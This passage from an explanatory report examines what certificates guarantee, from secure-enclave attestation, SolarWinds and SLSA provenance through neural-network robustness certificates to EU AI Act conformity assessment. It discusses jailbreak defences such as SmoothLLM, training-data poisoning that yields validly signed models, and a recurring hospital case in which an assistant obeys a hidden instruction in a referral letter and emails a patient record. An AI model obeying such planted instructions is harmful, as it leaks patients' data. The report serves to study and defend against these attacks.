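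The security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) objected in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". An enclave is a protected area of this kind. The makers can answer that they stated the limit in their technical documents, as Hikvision stated that its cameras needed an isolated network.

Both sides have a point, and which one matters more depends on the customer. Some blockchain networks let anyone join with a home computer if it passes attestation. The operator of such a computer is the most likely attacker and has physical access to it, so the makers' assumption is false. A hospital that rents a server from a large cloud company is better protected, because the company has guards, cameras and locked cages. But the hospital still has to trust the company to control its staff, and many customers buy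 confidential computing to avoid trusting the cloud company.

The makers also partly choose what is in scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another attack that needed physical access and was outside the published threat model, but AMD still released protective updates for it, starting in December 2025.

Fabricked, a 2026 attack on AMD processors, can't be dismissed on the same grounds. Tom's Hardware reported that it let a malicious cloud host read a confidential virtual machine's memory and forge attestation reports. The attack used the motherboard's start-up firmware, which AMD's threat model treats as untrusted because the cloud provider controls it. The guarantee failed even though its stated assumptions were satisfied, as also happened with Infineon's chips.

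Since TEE.fail, some services have begun to check where a machine is. Chuang and colleagues describe two approaches: confirming that the hardware is in a secure data centre, and accepting only listed processors whose location someone has verified. Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* shows customers how to look up a processor's identifier in a registry of Google's machines. Apple keeps a permanent ledger of the Google hardware in its service. These checks would expose a key stolen from an unlisted computer in someone's garage but not one stolen from a listed server, so the customer still depends on the data centre's locks and staff.

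### SolarWinds and the signature on bad software

Even with perfect hardware, a measurement only shows that the software matches a reference value. If an attacker tampers with the software before its maker calculates that value, the tampered version will match. A digital signature on an update has the same limitation. In 2020, customers of the American company SolarWinds discovered that attackers had tampered with its updates before the company signed them.

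SolarWinds sold Orion, a program that large organisations use to monitor their networks. Intruders, whom the US government later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, broke into the computers SolarWinds used to build Orion. They installed software that waited for a build to begin, replaced one source file with a version containing a back door, and restored the original afterwards. A programmer who read the company's stored source code would not have found the back door.

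SolarWinds then signed the finished program with its genuine key and distributed it in updates from March 2020. Up to 18,000 customers installed an affected version. The intruders used the back door against a much smaller group, including nine US federal agencies and about 100 companies. The security company FireEye discovered the operation in December, after finding intruders in its own network.

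The signature was valid throughout. It correctly showed that the update came from SolarWinds and that nobody had changed it since it was signed. Customers who checked it had followed good advice, and remote attestation would have confirmed that they were running the official version.

### Records of how software was built

A more informative signed statement describes how the software was made. The in-toto framework, developed mainly at New York University, does this for each step of production. The project's owner first signs a plan that lists the steps and who may carry them out. Whoever performs a step then signs a record with the hashes of its input and output files. The customer's computer checks that the right people signed and that the files leaving one step match those entering the next.

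If a reviewer approves a source file with one hash and the build machine compiles a file with another, the hashes in their records won't match, and the customer can reject the program. Comparing hashes could have exposed the swapped file at SolarWinds, but only if the recording tool had read the file after the swap and the intruders had not tampered with the tool. The intruders controlled the build machine, so neither condition was safe to assume.

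SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, grades the protection of the build itself. Google proposed it in 2021, and the Open Source Security Foundation now maintains it. Its central document is the provenance, a signed record, usually in in-toto's format, of which source and which build service produced a program. Version 1.0 has three build levels above zero:

- At level 1, provenance exists, though it may be incomplete or easy to forge.
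- At level 2, a hosted build service generates and signs the provenance.
- At level 3, the service also isolates builds from each other and keeps the signing key out of their reach.

SLSA level 3 makes it much harder for one malicious build to affect another or to forge its own record. But it depends on the build service being trustworthy, so an intruder who takes over the whole service, roughly as happened at SolarWinds, can make it sign a false record. SLSA levels, like EALs, also don't grade whether the program is secure, and a level 3 program can still contain many bugs written by its own programmers.

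A better defence against a corrupted build machine is to build the same source on two or more independent systems and compare the hashes of the results. An attacker then has to corrupt every system in the same way. SolarWinds adopted parallel builds after the attack. The method requires the same source to produce identical output every time, which takes some work because compilers often insert details such as the date.

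### Signed models

Similar tools now exist for AI. The Open Source Security Foundation released version 1.0 of its model-signing tool in April 2025. The tool calculates a hash for each file in a model and signs the list of hashes. A hospital that downloads the model can recalculate the hashes to detect whether anyone has altered the weights since the developer signed them. The same hashes can serve as reference values for remote attestation, so the hospital could check that a server has loaded the expected weights.

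The signature doesn't show what data the developer used to train the model. If someone secretly added harmful examples to the training data, the developer could sign the resulting weights without knowing, as SolarWinds did with its update. SLSA-style provenance can record the training program and the hashes of the data, so an investigator can later find every model trained on a bad file.

Comparing independent builds is much less practical for models. Training a large one can cost many millions of dollars, and two runs on the same data usually produce different weights, and therefore different hashes, because the GPUs may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. Outsiders mostly have to accept the developer's record of the training, or look for signs of tampering in how the finished model behaves.

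## What does a mathematical robustness certificate for a neural network guarantee?

A robustness certificate is a proof that a neural network's prediction for one particular input stays the same if the input changes by less than a stated distance. This is a narrow guarantee about the model's behaviour, but a signature on the model's weights gives none. Independent bodies issue the certificates discussed so far, whereas a program calculates this one, and anyone who has the model can repeat the calculation.

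Researchers developed these proofs because of adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. Suppose a hospital uses a network to sort photographs of moles into "harmless" and "suspicious". An attacker can often change the network's answer by altering the colours too slightly for a doctor to notice. Many defences worked against the attacks their inventors tried but failed against stronger ones. A test score, such as 80% of attacks withstood, allows for failures, so one more failure doesn't contradict it. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) explains that a certified claim is stricter, because a single counterexample within the stated distance refutes it.

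### Noise and a majority vote

Randomized smoothing is the best-known method for large networks. Earlier papers proved weaker guarantees for it, and *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the strongest guarantee possible without further knowledge of the network.

The method turns an existing network into a new, "smoothed" classifier. A program makes many copies of the picture, adds different random noise to each, and has the network label them all. The smoothed classifier's answer is the most common label. To certify that answer, Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label and another 100,000 to estimate how often it wins. The label is then certain to stay the same within the radius

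*R* = (*σ*/2)(Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*<sub>A</sub>) − Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*<sub>B</sub>))

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the noise, on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1. The network gives a noisy copy the winning label with probability at least *p*<sub>A</sub> and the runner-up with probability at most *p*<sub>B</sub>. Φ<sup>−1</sup> converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so Φ<sup>−1</sup>(0.99) is about 2.33 and Φ<sup>−1</sup>(0.01) is about −2.33. *R* is a distance between two pictures, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in every colour value.

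If *σ* = 0.5, *p*<sub>A</sub> = 0.99 and *p*<sub>B</sub> = 0.01, then *R* ≈ 0.25 × 4.65 ≈ 1.16.

The proof is easiest to follow with only two labels. It starts from the network that is easiest to fool among those that give 99% of the noisy copies the winning label. In that network, a flat boundary separates the two labels, at right angles to the direction in which the attacker moves the picture. Since 99% of the copies fall on one side, the boundary is 2.33 standard deviations of the noise from the picture, a distance of 1.16 when *σ* is 0.5. If the attacker moves the picture by less than that, more than half of the noisy copies still get the winning label. Every other network with the same 99% is at least as hard to fool, so the guarantee covers it too.

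### How far 1.16 is

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. A distance of 1.16 allows each of them to change by 1.16/√150,528, or about 0.003, if the change is spread evenly. Image files usually store each value in steps of 1/255, or about 0.004, so this change is less than one step and too small to see. An attacker can also concentrate the change on fewer values. Cohen and colleagues calculate that a distance of 1.0 is enough to change one value by all 255 steps, or a thousand values by 8 steps each.

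The noise is far larger than the changes it protects against, roughly 0.5 per value compared with 0.003. More noise gives a larger radius but makes the pictures harder to recognise. The number of copies also limits the radius, because even if all 100,000 get the same label, the program can't rule out that a few others would get a different one. This caps the radius at about 3.8*σ*, or 1.9 in the example.

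### Certified accuracy and the chance of error

Researchers usually report a network's certified accuracy at radius *r*, which is the share of test pictures that the network labels correctly and for which the program certifies a radius of at least *r*. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues reached 37% at radius 1.0 with a network that labelled 57% of the pictures correctly when no one had tampered with them.

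Later methods remove the noise with an image-cleaning network before classifying the picture. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, report that one such method certifies the correct label for 52.4% of test pictures at radius 1.0. The other 47.6% get either a wrong label or no certificate at that radius.

Each certificate also has a small chance of being wrong, because the program estimates *p*<sub>A</sub> from a sample. Cohen and colleagues used 99.9% confidence, so the chance that the program returns too large a radius is at most 0.1%. A hospital that certified 10,000 pictures could expect up to ten false certificates. In daily use, the program takes a vote with far fewer copies and gives no answer if the result is close. An attacker who stays inside the radius can't reverse the true majority but may be able to bring it near a tie, leaving the hospital without an answer.

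A second family of methods avoids sampling by building the network so that its scores can't change faster than a known rate *L* as the input changes. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on these networks, gives the radius as the gap between the two highest scores divided by *L*√2. If the scores are 3.0 and 1.6 and *L* is 1, the radius is about 0.99. The calculation takes a single run of the network and has no statistical error, but these networks are less accurate. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled them up to two billion parameters and certified 22.4% of ImageNet pictures at radius 1.0, less than half of what smoothing achieves.

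Both families rely on proofs about exact numbers, but computers round numbers. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) describes attacks that exploit rounding errors to find adversarial examples inside a certified radius. Ordinary programming mistakes can do more damage. Brau and colleagues describe a certifying program that declared a network robust on 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits, although researchers found adversarial examples within the certified radius for an even larger share of the set. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks* (2025) presents a replacement, written by the researchers who exposed the flaw, with a machine-checked proof of the kind that exists for some conventional software.

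### Wrong answers with large certificates

Even a flawless certificate establishes only that a prediction is stable. If the network confidently mistakes a melanoma for a harmless mole, the certificate guarantees the same mistake on every nearly identical picture. Researchers can exclude such mistakes from certified accuracy because they know the right label for each test picture, but a hospital doesn't know the right label for a new patient's mole.

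The distance also matches human judgement poorly. Brightening every colour value by five steps out of 255 is barely noticeable, but it moves the picture by about 7.6, more than six times the radius in the example. But darkening a spot of five by five pixels by 25 steps moves the picture by only 0.85, which is within the radius. If that spot were an early sign of disease, the certificate would guarantee that the network gives the same answer with or without it.

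In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) exploited the first mismatch. They altered pictures with smooth, natural-looking changes that were large by the certificate's measure, chosen to place each picture far inside the region the classifier assigns to a wrong label. The smoothed classifier then gave the wrong label with a large certified radius, in one case labelling a black swan as a hook.

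For CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures, the altered pictures had larger certified radii on average than the originals at every noise level, for example 0.65 against 0.47 at *σ* = 0.5. Ghiasi and colleagues write that this held generally, but their ImageNet figures support it only at the lowest noise level, and barely (0.31 against 0.30). At the highest level, the altered pictures averaged 0.64 and the originals 1.04. To save computing time, they tried only ten wrong labels per ImageNet picture, so a fuller search might have found larger radii. Even with the smaller radii, a wrong answer can come with a sizable certificate.

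Ghiasi and colleagues stress that the certificates remain technically correct, since no picture within the certified radius of the altered picture gets a different label. The original swan picture lies outside that radius. A hospital that took a large radius as a sign that nobody had tampered with a picture would be misreading the certificate.

### The argument over whether such certificates provide security

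Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) developed this kind of problem into a general criticism in *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*. They call the first gap a "paradox of detection without distinction". The program certifies the picture it receives without checking whether that picture is clean or already altered. A certificate of 1.16 rules out that someone made the picture from a differently labelled original with a change smaller than 1.16, but a real attacker can make a larger change. A missing certificate isn't evidence of an attack either, because many clean pictures don't get one.

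Cullen and colleagues also object that practitioners have no clear criteria for comparing certification schemes, and that the word "guaranteed" may lead users to expect more security than they get. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) supports the first objection by proving that a trivial classifier can score arbitrarily high on average certified radius, a widely used measure of progress. For example, a network that labels every mole harmless never changes its answer, so the radius within which its answer stays the same is unlimited for every picture.

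Two years earlier, *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) had defended these certificates (ℓp is the mathematical name for this family of distances). The paper argues that resisting small changes is a minimal requirement for networks in security-critical work, and that proofs end the cycle in which each new attack defeats the last defence. The later criticism does not refute either argument. A network that an invisible change can fool is unfit for such work, and a sound proof still holds when someone invents a better attack, as long as the attack stays within the radius. But meeting a minimal requirement is not evidence that a system is secure, and Cullen and colleagues were mainly concerned with users who assume it is.

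In practice, there is still a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, though the 2023 defence suggested that it may not be fundamental. When Hu and colleagues trained their largest network for a radius of 1.0 instead of 0.14, its accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 57% to 41%.

Some researchers have since worked on inputs that arrive already altered. *MRCert* (2026) presents a method that can certify some pictures even after an attacker has covered part of them with a patch. It certified more of these pictures than an older voting method did. The older method also made more mistakes on clean pictures, and an attacker could exploit those mistakes to get wrong labels certified.

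### Distance between texts

A word can't be changed by a small numerical amount such as 0.003, so certificates for text need another measure of change. The usual choice is edit distance, which *AdaptDel* (2025) defines as the smallest number of deletions, insertions and substitutions that turn one text into another. *AdaptDel* certifies programs that sort texts into categories. It smooths by deleting random parts of the text instead of adding noise, and it expresses the certificate as a number of edits.

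Edit distance reflects changes in meaning even less well than the image measure reflects changes in appearance. Removing "not" from "do not give penicillin" reverses the instruction, while a faithful paraphrase of a letter may be hundreds of edits away from the original. The hidden instruction in the hospital's referral letter would have added at least a dozen words, so a certificate for three edits would not have covered it.

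Language models are harder to certify than text classifiers. Most are transformers, which rely on a mechanism called attention, and standard attention has no limit on how fast its output can change. Designers can modify it, but Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer certified in this way at radii comparable to those of older image networks. A language model also writes text instead of choosing a label, so researchers must first reduce its behaviour to a question with few answers, such as whether it refuses a harmful request.

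SmoothLLM does this for jailbreaks, prompts written to make a model break its safety rules. It makes *N* copies of the prompt, changes random characters in each, and takes a majority vote on whether the model's responses break the rules. Let *a* be the probability that the attack fails on one altered copy. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives the probability that the defence holds as

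∑<sub>*t* ≥ *N*/2</sub> C(*N*, *t*) *a*<sup>*t*</sup>(1 − *a*)<sup>*N*−*t*</sup>

where C(*N*, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* copies out of *N*. With ten copies and *a* = 0.8, the defence holds 99.4% of the time. With *a* = 0.5, it holds only 62% of the time.

The certificate therefore depends on *a*, which the original proof calculates by assuming that an attack always fails once *k* or more of its characters have changed. According to *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025), that assumption rarely holds. In its experiments, the attacks' success rate fell gradually as more characters changed. The paper replaces the assumption with a weaker one, that the attack fails with at least a given probability, and derives a weaker guarantee. Anyone relying on that guarantee has to estimate the probability from known attacks, which brings back some of the uncertainty that proofs were supposed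 to remove.

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) certifies that a model will keep refusing a harmful request even if an attacker changes up to a given number of tokens (the words or word fragments that the model processes). Refusal is the only correct answer in this measure of certified accuracy, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. The evaluation therefore includes a separate test of general knowledge to measure how much the defence reduces the model's usefulness.

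Accidental changes such as typing errors are a milder problem, but the guarantees against them are still partial. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) reports that ordinary models can be certified on some tasks "to a limited extent", and that additional training raises the share of certified examples. The guarantee allows a set proportion of failures. The certificate for a single example also requires the clean version of the text, but a hospital that receives a letter from outside has only the version that arrived, which may already contain errors.

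Certificates for models that read both pictures and text usually cover one part of the input. The method in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) protects the picture in a prompt but not the accompanying words. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, finds that certification is best suited to individual perception components, such as the part that turns a picture into numbers for the language model. According to the survey, current guarantees mostly do not cover writing text or following instructions. The hospital's assistant went wrong by following an instruction. A certificate for its image reader could have confirmed that small changes to a scanned letter would not alter how the assistant read it, but the assistant would still have read the hidden sentence and sent the record.

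## What do laws and schemes for AI certify?

Robustness certificates for models and ISO/IEC 42001 certificates for the way companies manage AI are voluntary. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, will require some checks before a company may sell certain kinds of AI.

The Act applies most of these checks to an "AI system", which is narrower than a "system" as this report has used the word so far. An AI system is the product a supplier (the "provider") puts on the market, such as a program that ranks job applicants, together with its model and instructions. It excludes the customer's staff, settings and other equipment, so it is still a large component rather than a whole system.

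### Which AI the Act covers

Under the EU AI Act, only "high-risk" AI systems need a conformity assessment, the legal procedure for showing that a product meets a law's requirements before sale. Some systems are high-risk because they have a use the Act lists, such as identifying people by their faces, selecting job applicants or deciding which emergency patients to treat first. Others are high-risk because the safety of the product they are part of depends on them, and EU law already requires an outside safety check of that product, as it does for many medical devices.

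The hospital's assistant probably belongs to neither group, because looking up records and drafting letters are not on the list and the assistant isn't part of a medical device. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, also clarifies that AI used only for user assistance, efficiency or automation is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The list classifies AI by its purpose, so access to every patient's record does not make the assistant high-risk. If the assistant is in neither group, the Act requires no conformity assessment for it.

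The language model inside the assistant is a "general-purpose AI model", for which the Act has separate rules. Since August 2025, makers of such models have had to document them and give information to companies that build on them. Makers of the most capable models must also test them for serious risks and protect them against theft, but they don't receive a certificate for doing so. Several large makers have signed a code of practice, but the European Union notes that such codes do not create a legal presumption of conformity. The hospital can therefore ask its supplier for the model's documentation, but not for a certificate under the Act.

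### Self-assessment and notified bodies

Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, either the provider or a notified body (an independent assessor designated by a national authority) carries out the assessment. The choice depends partly on harmonised standards, which are European technical standards that the EU has officially recognised as a way to meet a law's requirements.

| High-risk AI system | Who assesses it | Requirements apply from |
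|---|---|---|
| Biometrics, such as identifying faces | Provider or notified body if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Other listed uses, such as hiring or emergency triage | Provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products and their safety components, such as medical devices | Whoever the law on that product requires | 2 August 2028 |

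A provider that assesses itself checks its own quality management and technical documentation, and confirms that it developed the AI system as documented. It then signs a declaration and adds the CE mark, the sign that a product meets EU law, but it receives no certificate. A notified body, which is an outside assessor, examines the same material, can run tests, and issues a certificate that lasts up to four years for a listed use or up to five for a regulated product. The CE mark looks the same in both cases, but after an outside assessment the notified body's identification number appears beside it.

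So if the hospital bought a program to rank emergency patients by urgency, the program's CE mark would normally rest on the provider's own assessment. The provider knows its product best, and authorities can inspect the product later and impose fines. The Commission can extend outside assessment to more of the listed uses. Before doing so, it must consider how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies, so the present arrangement partly reflects a shortage of assessors.

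A program that looks for tumours in scans would usually follow the medical-device rules, and one notified body could check it against both those rules and the AI Act. The July 2026 amendment makes clear that adding high-risk AI to a product does not by itself require the manufacturer to hire an outside assessor. If the product's own law allows self-assessment based on harmonised standards, the manufacturer can still use that option, but it must then also apply recognised standards or specifications for all of the AI Act's requirements.

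Notified bodies also have a scope. The amendment added a list of codes for the types of AI that each body may assess, such as AI that processes images or generative AI. "Agentic AI", which acts on a user's behalf as the hospital's assistant does, shares a code with every other emerging technology that the rest of the list doesn't cover, so the code alone is weak evidence that an assessor has experience with agents.

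### Suppliers and later changes

The provider of a high-risk AI system often buys the model and other parts from other companies. It has to agree in writing with these suppliers on the information, technical access and help they will give so that it can meet the Act's requirements. The July 2026 amendment made breaches of this rule punishable by fines. The agreement serves a similar purpose to the guide that comes with a smartcard's chip, but no second laboratory checks whether the provider followed the supplier's advice.

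CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from a Brussels research centre, notes that real supply chains are often far more complex and changeable than the roles the Act defines. The rule also exempts people who publish free and open-source tools other than general-purpose models. Providers may therefore have no such agreement for shared programs like the one attackers poisoned in the LiteLLM case.

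A customer can become a provider by changing an AI system's purpose. If the hospital turned its letter-writing assistant into a triage tool, the hospital would take on the provider's duties, including the conformity assessment. The original supplier would have to hand over documentation and describe known weaknesses, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

A conformity assessment does not automatically cover later versions of an AI system. Under the European Commission's *Recital 128*, a system counts as new and needs another assessment if its purpose changes or if it undergoes a change that may affect compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. Changes that result from an AI system's continued learning after sale are exempt if the provider described them in advance and included them in the first assessment.

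The recital doesn't mention replacing one language model with another, which suppliers do every few months. A new model could change how often a triage tool follows hidden instructions, so it would be hard to argue that compliance was unaffected. The Act is stricter here than ISO/IEC 42001, under which a supplier keeps its certificate when it changes models. Complying with the Act will also cost more if each new model requires another assessment.

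### Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

The European Commission's *Article 15* contains the requirements closest to security. High-risk AI systems must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Accuracy is how often the output is right, robustness is how well the AI copes with errors and faults, and cybersecurity is how well it withstands deliberate attacks. The provider must state the level of accuracy in the instructions for use, but the Act sets no minimum figure for any of the three.

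The article lists attacks specific to AI. In the wording given by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, providers must take measures, "where appropriate", against manipulation of training data or pre-trained components, inputs designed to make the model err, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. The article doesn't name prompt injection, but the description of inputs designed to cause mistakes covers it reasonably well. The article also requires resistance to outsiders who try to alter an AI system's output. A provider of a high-risk assistant could hardly ignore prompt injection, but would have to decide how much protection is appropriate.

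Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal shortcomings in Article 15 and in Article 55, which covers the most capable general-purpose models. Article 55 requires cybersecurity for the model and the computers it runs on but, unlike Article 15, does not mention robustness. A model's maker could therefore protect the weights well against theft and leave the companies that build on the model to deal with its mistakes.

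If Article 15 applied to the hospital's assistant, the supplier would have to show what it had done about letters with hidden instructions. A mathematical robustness certificate could be part of the evidence, but the Act does not require one, and a certificate for small changes to an image would not cover hidden instructions in a letter.

### When a cybersecurity certificate counts

Under the European Commission's *Article 42*, an AI system with a certificate from a recognised EU cybersecurity scheme is presumed to meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements "in so far as" the certificate covers them. The EUCC, which applies the Common Criteria, is such a scheme.

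Suppose the triage program has an EUCC certificate, and its security target covers passwords, encrypted connections and signed updates. The authorities would presume that these protections are adequate. The provider would still have to show how it deals with poisoned training data and misleading inputs. The security target could include a claim about hidden instructions, but the laboratory would then need a reliable way to test it.

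The certificate also doesn't cover accuracy and robustness, two of Article 15's three subjects. The recital that explains the rule, which Mishcon de Reya also publishes, states that the presumption doesn't affect the requirements for either. A triage program with perfect access controls could still rank patients badly when a nurse makes a typing error.

The rule applies to certificates for the AI system itself, so a certificate for the hospital's server chip would not give the assistant a presumption of conformity. The provider could still offer the chip's certificate as evidence, but would have to explain how it relates to Article 15.

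The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software products that connect to a device or network, whether or not they contain AI. Makers must sell them without known exploitable vulnerabilities and supply security updates. They have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since September 2026, and most of the other duties begin on 11 December 2027. Makers can assess most products themselves, but stricter procedures apply to "important" products, such as operating systems, and "critical" ones, such as smartcards.

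A high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act, if its declaration of conformity shows the level of protection that Article 15 requires. The July 2026 amendment copied this rule into the AI Act as a new paragraph of Article 42. The amendment's recitals keep the condition about the declaration and state that the relationship between the two laws has not changed, although the new paragraph omits the words "in so far as", which might suggest a broader exemption.

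Makers of some important and critical products can't rely on self-assessment under the AI Act for cybersecurity. They must follow the Cyber Resilience Act's procedure instead, according to Springlex's *Article 12 High-risk AI systems*, an unofficial copy of the rule. An outside assessor may therefore check such a product's cybersecurity while its provider alone checks its accuracy.

EUCC certificates also count towards the Cyber Resilience Act, but only for the requirements they cover, according to another Springlex page. A provider could use one certificate to support its declaration under the Cyber Resilience Act, and then use that declaration for Article 15. At each step, the provider needs other evidence for anything missing from the original security target, such as hidden instructions if the laboratory never tested them.

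The Cyber Resilience Act would cover the hospital's server. It would also cover the assistant if the supplier sells it as software to install, but generally not if staff use it only as a service through a web browser.

The EUCC may change, because in January 2026 the Commission proposed replacing the law it is based on, the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019. The proposal would speed up the writing of new schemes, normally to 12 months, and let organisations certify their overall "cyber posture" as well as their products. Under such a scheme, the hospital could seek a certificate for its own security. Until Parliament and the Council adopt a replacement, existing EUCC certificates remain based on the 2019 Act. The AI Act, as amended in July 2026, also still refers to the 2019 Act.

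### Postponed dates and missing standards

The requirements for high-risk AI were originally due to apply in August 2026 for listed uses and August 2027 for regulated products. The July 2026 amendment postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, respectively. The European Union said this was mainly because the standards, national authorities and assessment arrangements were late.

As of December 2026, the Act doesn't yet require any provider to have completed a conformity assessment. If a brochure calls a hiring program "AI Act compliant", the provider may have prepared sensibly, but the requirements for such programs don't yet apply. Other parts of the Act already apply, and Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) explains that national authorities gained their enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, though they can use them only where governments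 have set up the authorities.

Older products get a further exemption. If a provider lawfully sells even one unit of a high-risk AI system before the new date, it can keep selling the same type and model without an assessment until it significantly changes the design. In 2029 a company could be choosing between two hiring programs, one assessed and one exempt because it was first sold in November 2027. The exemption also gives providers a reason to delay improvements that would count as significant design changes. It ends on 2 August 2030 for AI intended for public authorities, so a public hospital could use an unassessed triage program until then.

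One of the missing standards, EN 18286 on quality management for AI providers, appeared in July 2026. The British Standards Institution (BSI), which publishes standards and also sells certification, announced it in *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026). The announcement presents the standard as giving a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. Legally, that presumption begins only when the EU publishes a reference to the standard in its Official Journal, and it extends only to the requirements that the standard covers. Like ISO/IEC 42001, EN 18286 is about how a company organises its work, and it doesn't specify how often an assistant may obey a hidden instruction before its cybersecurity stops being "appropriate".

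### The British Standards Institution's schemes

In the meantime, private certifiers have started to offer their own checks. Singal (2026), in *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*, reported three new schemes from BSI in October, each examining something different.

The biometrics scheme is a conformity assessment under the AI Act. It covers AI that identifies people at a distance, infers their emotions, or groups them by physical or behavioural traits. BSI (2026) announced in March that the Dutch accreditation body had given it temporary accreditation for this work. An accredited assessor can act as a notified body only after a national authority has designated it. If the hospital bought a face-recognition system for its entrances, it could use this scheme's results for that system, but not for the assistant.

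The language-model scheme is a testing service for companies that have adapted a model to their own use. According to BSI's *AI Performance Assessment for Large Language Models*, it tests the adapted model in realistic uses against defined, measurable criteria, to show whether its output is accurate, relevant, safe and reliable. This comes closer to the hospital's problem than any of the hospital's four documents, because it would test the assistant's behaviour. The hospital's leak could still happen after a perfect score if the criteria didn't cover letters with hidden text, or if the tests ran without the assistant's ability to send messages.

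BSI's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a list of its services, describes the third scheme as an independent assessment, against recognised risk frameworks, of how a company identifies, controls and manages the risks of an AI product. It is narrower than an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which covers a company's management of AI in general. For the hospital, the assessment could show whether the supplier had thought about hidden instructions and chosen a response, but not whether the response works.

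On the same list, BSI labels all three schemes "assessment" and some other services, including ISO/IEC 42001 certification, "get certified". The label doesn't always show what the customer receives. *AI Performance* (2025), a BSI leaflet for investors, describes an earlier service that checks whether an AI system or one of its components meets the manufacturer's claims about performance, bias and robustness. BSI lists this service under "get certified", but according to the leaflet, the customer receives a confirmation letter.

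Biometric Update's *Corsight facial intelligence earns AI trust mark from independent UK standards body* reported on what seems to be an assessment of this kind. BSI examined a company's face-recognition software with controlled data sets, checked it for bias and tested it on degraded data. The trade publication called the result a "trust mark" in the headline and a "certification" in the text. It also called the company's ISO 42001 certificate an "accreditation". The tests may well have been thorough, but a police force that bought the software would need to know which claims BSI checked, just as the buyer of a Common Criteria product needs the security target.

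BSI also lists a certification for AI agents under a scheme called AIUC, with an audit and tests of safety, security, reliability and operational controls. Of the services listed, this one is for the type of system most like the hospital's assistant. The hospital would have to find out whether the tests included its own connections to patient records and e-mail, or only the supplier's standard version.

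### Which certificates the UK market is ready for

The UK government has asked which parts of the AI assurance market are ready for certification. It has a commercial interest in the answer, as DSIT, its technology department, valued the market at £1.01 billion in 2024 and thought it could pass £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption fall. DSIT's September 2025 roadmap considers how customers could tell good assurance from bad. *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025), from the accountants' institute ICAEW, notes that the government did not settle on a single model.

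The roadmap considers certifying or registering the people who assess AI, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting the firms they work for. According to BABL AI's *UK Roadmap Targets Quality, Skills, and Innovation*, a summary by an auditing company, the roadmap treats certifying or registering people as the most promising step in the near term and leaves the other two for later. None of the three would certify an AI system itself.

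The order makes sense, because a register of professionals needs only some agreement on what an assessor should know. Certifying a process requires agreement on how to test an AI system, and accrediting a firm requires a standard to accredit it against. Both are still developing. For example, *ISO/IEC DIS 42007* (2026) is draft international guidance on how to design conformity assessment schemes for AI systems. DIN, the German standards institute, was collecting comments on it until November 2026.

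The UK government promised a framework of the skills assessors need, a fund for new assurance methods, and a consortium to work towards an AI assurance profession. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* reports that the consortium has since started work, and that its members include the Chartered Quality Institute and BCS itself, the professional body for computing.

A register should help customers avoid people with no relevant training, but it may guarantee little more. Only licensed accountants may sign SOC 2 reports, and near-identical reports have still been a problem. A register would make it easier for the hospital to find someone competent to test the assistant, but the hospital would still have to pay for the work and decide what the tester should try.

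### The United States

The United States has no general law that requires certification of AI models or systems. California's SB 53, passed in September 2025, requires developers of the most capable models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. New York City requires an independent audit of automated hiring tools, but only for bias. Medical devices that contain AI often need Food and Drug Administration authorisation, which covers the device for a stated use. A bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025 would make developers submit advanced models for government testing before release. SB 813, a Californian bill from the same year, proposed voluntary certification by private bodies but did not become law. An American hospital could use the letter-writing assistant without a certificate for it, although federal health-privacy rules would require the hospital to analyse the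 risks to its patients' records.

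## Can an AI system be assured end to end?

A conformity assessment under the EU's AI Act covers the product the supplier sells. To assure the hospital's assistant end to end, someone would also have to examine the hospital's staff, settings, patient records and e-mail, because the leak depended on them.

### One model, many systems

The same language model can be harmless in one product and dangerous in another. The hospital's assistant caused a leak because it followed the hidden instruction and had permission to send e-mail. If it had only been able to draft letters, the instruction would at worst have produced a strange draft for a clerk to delete.

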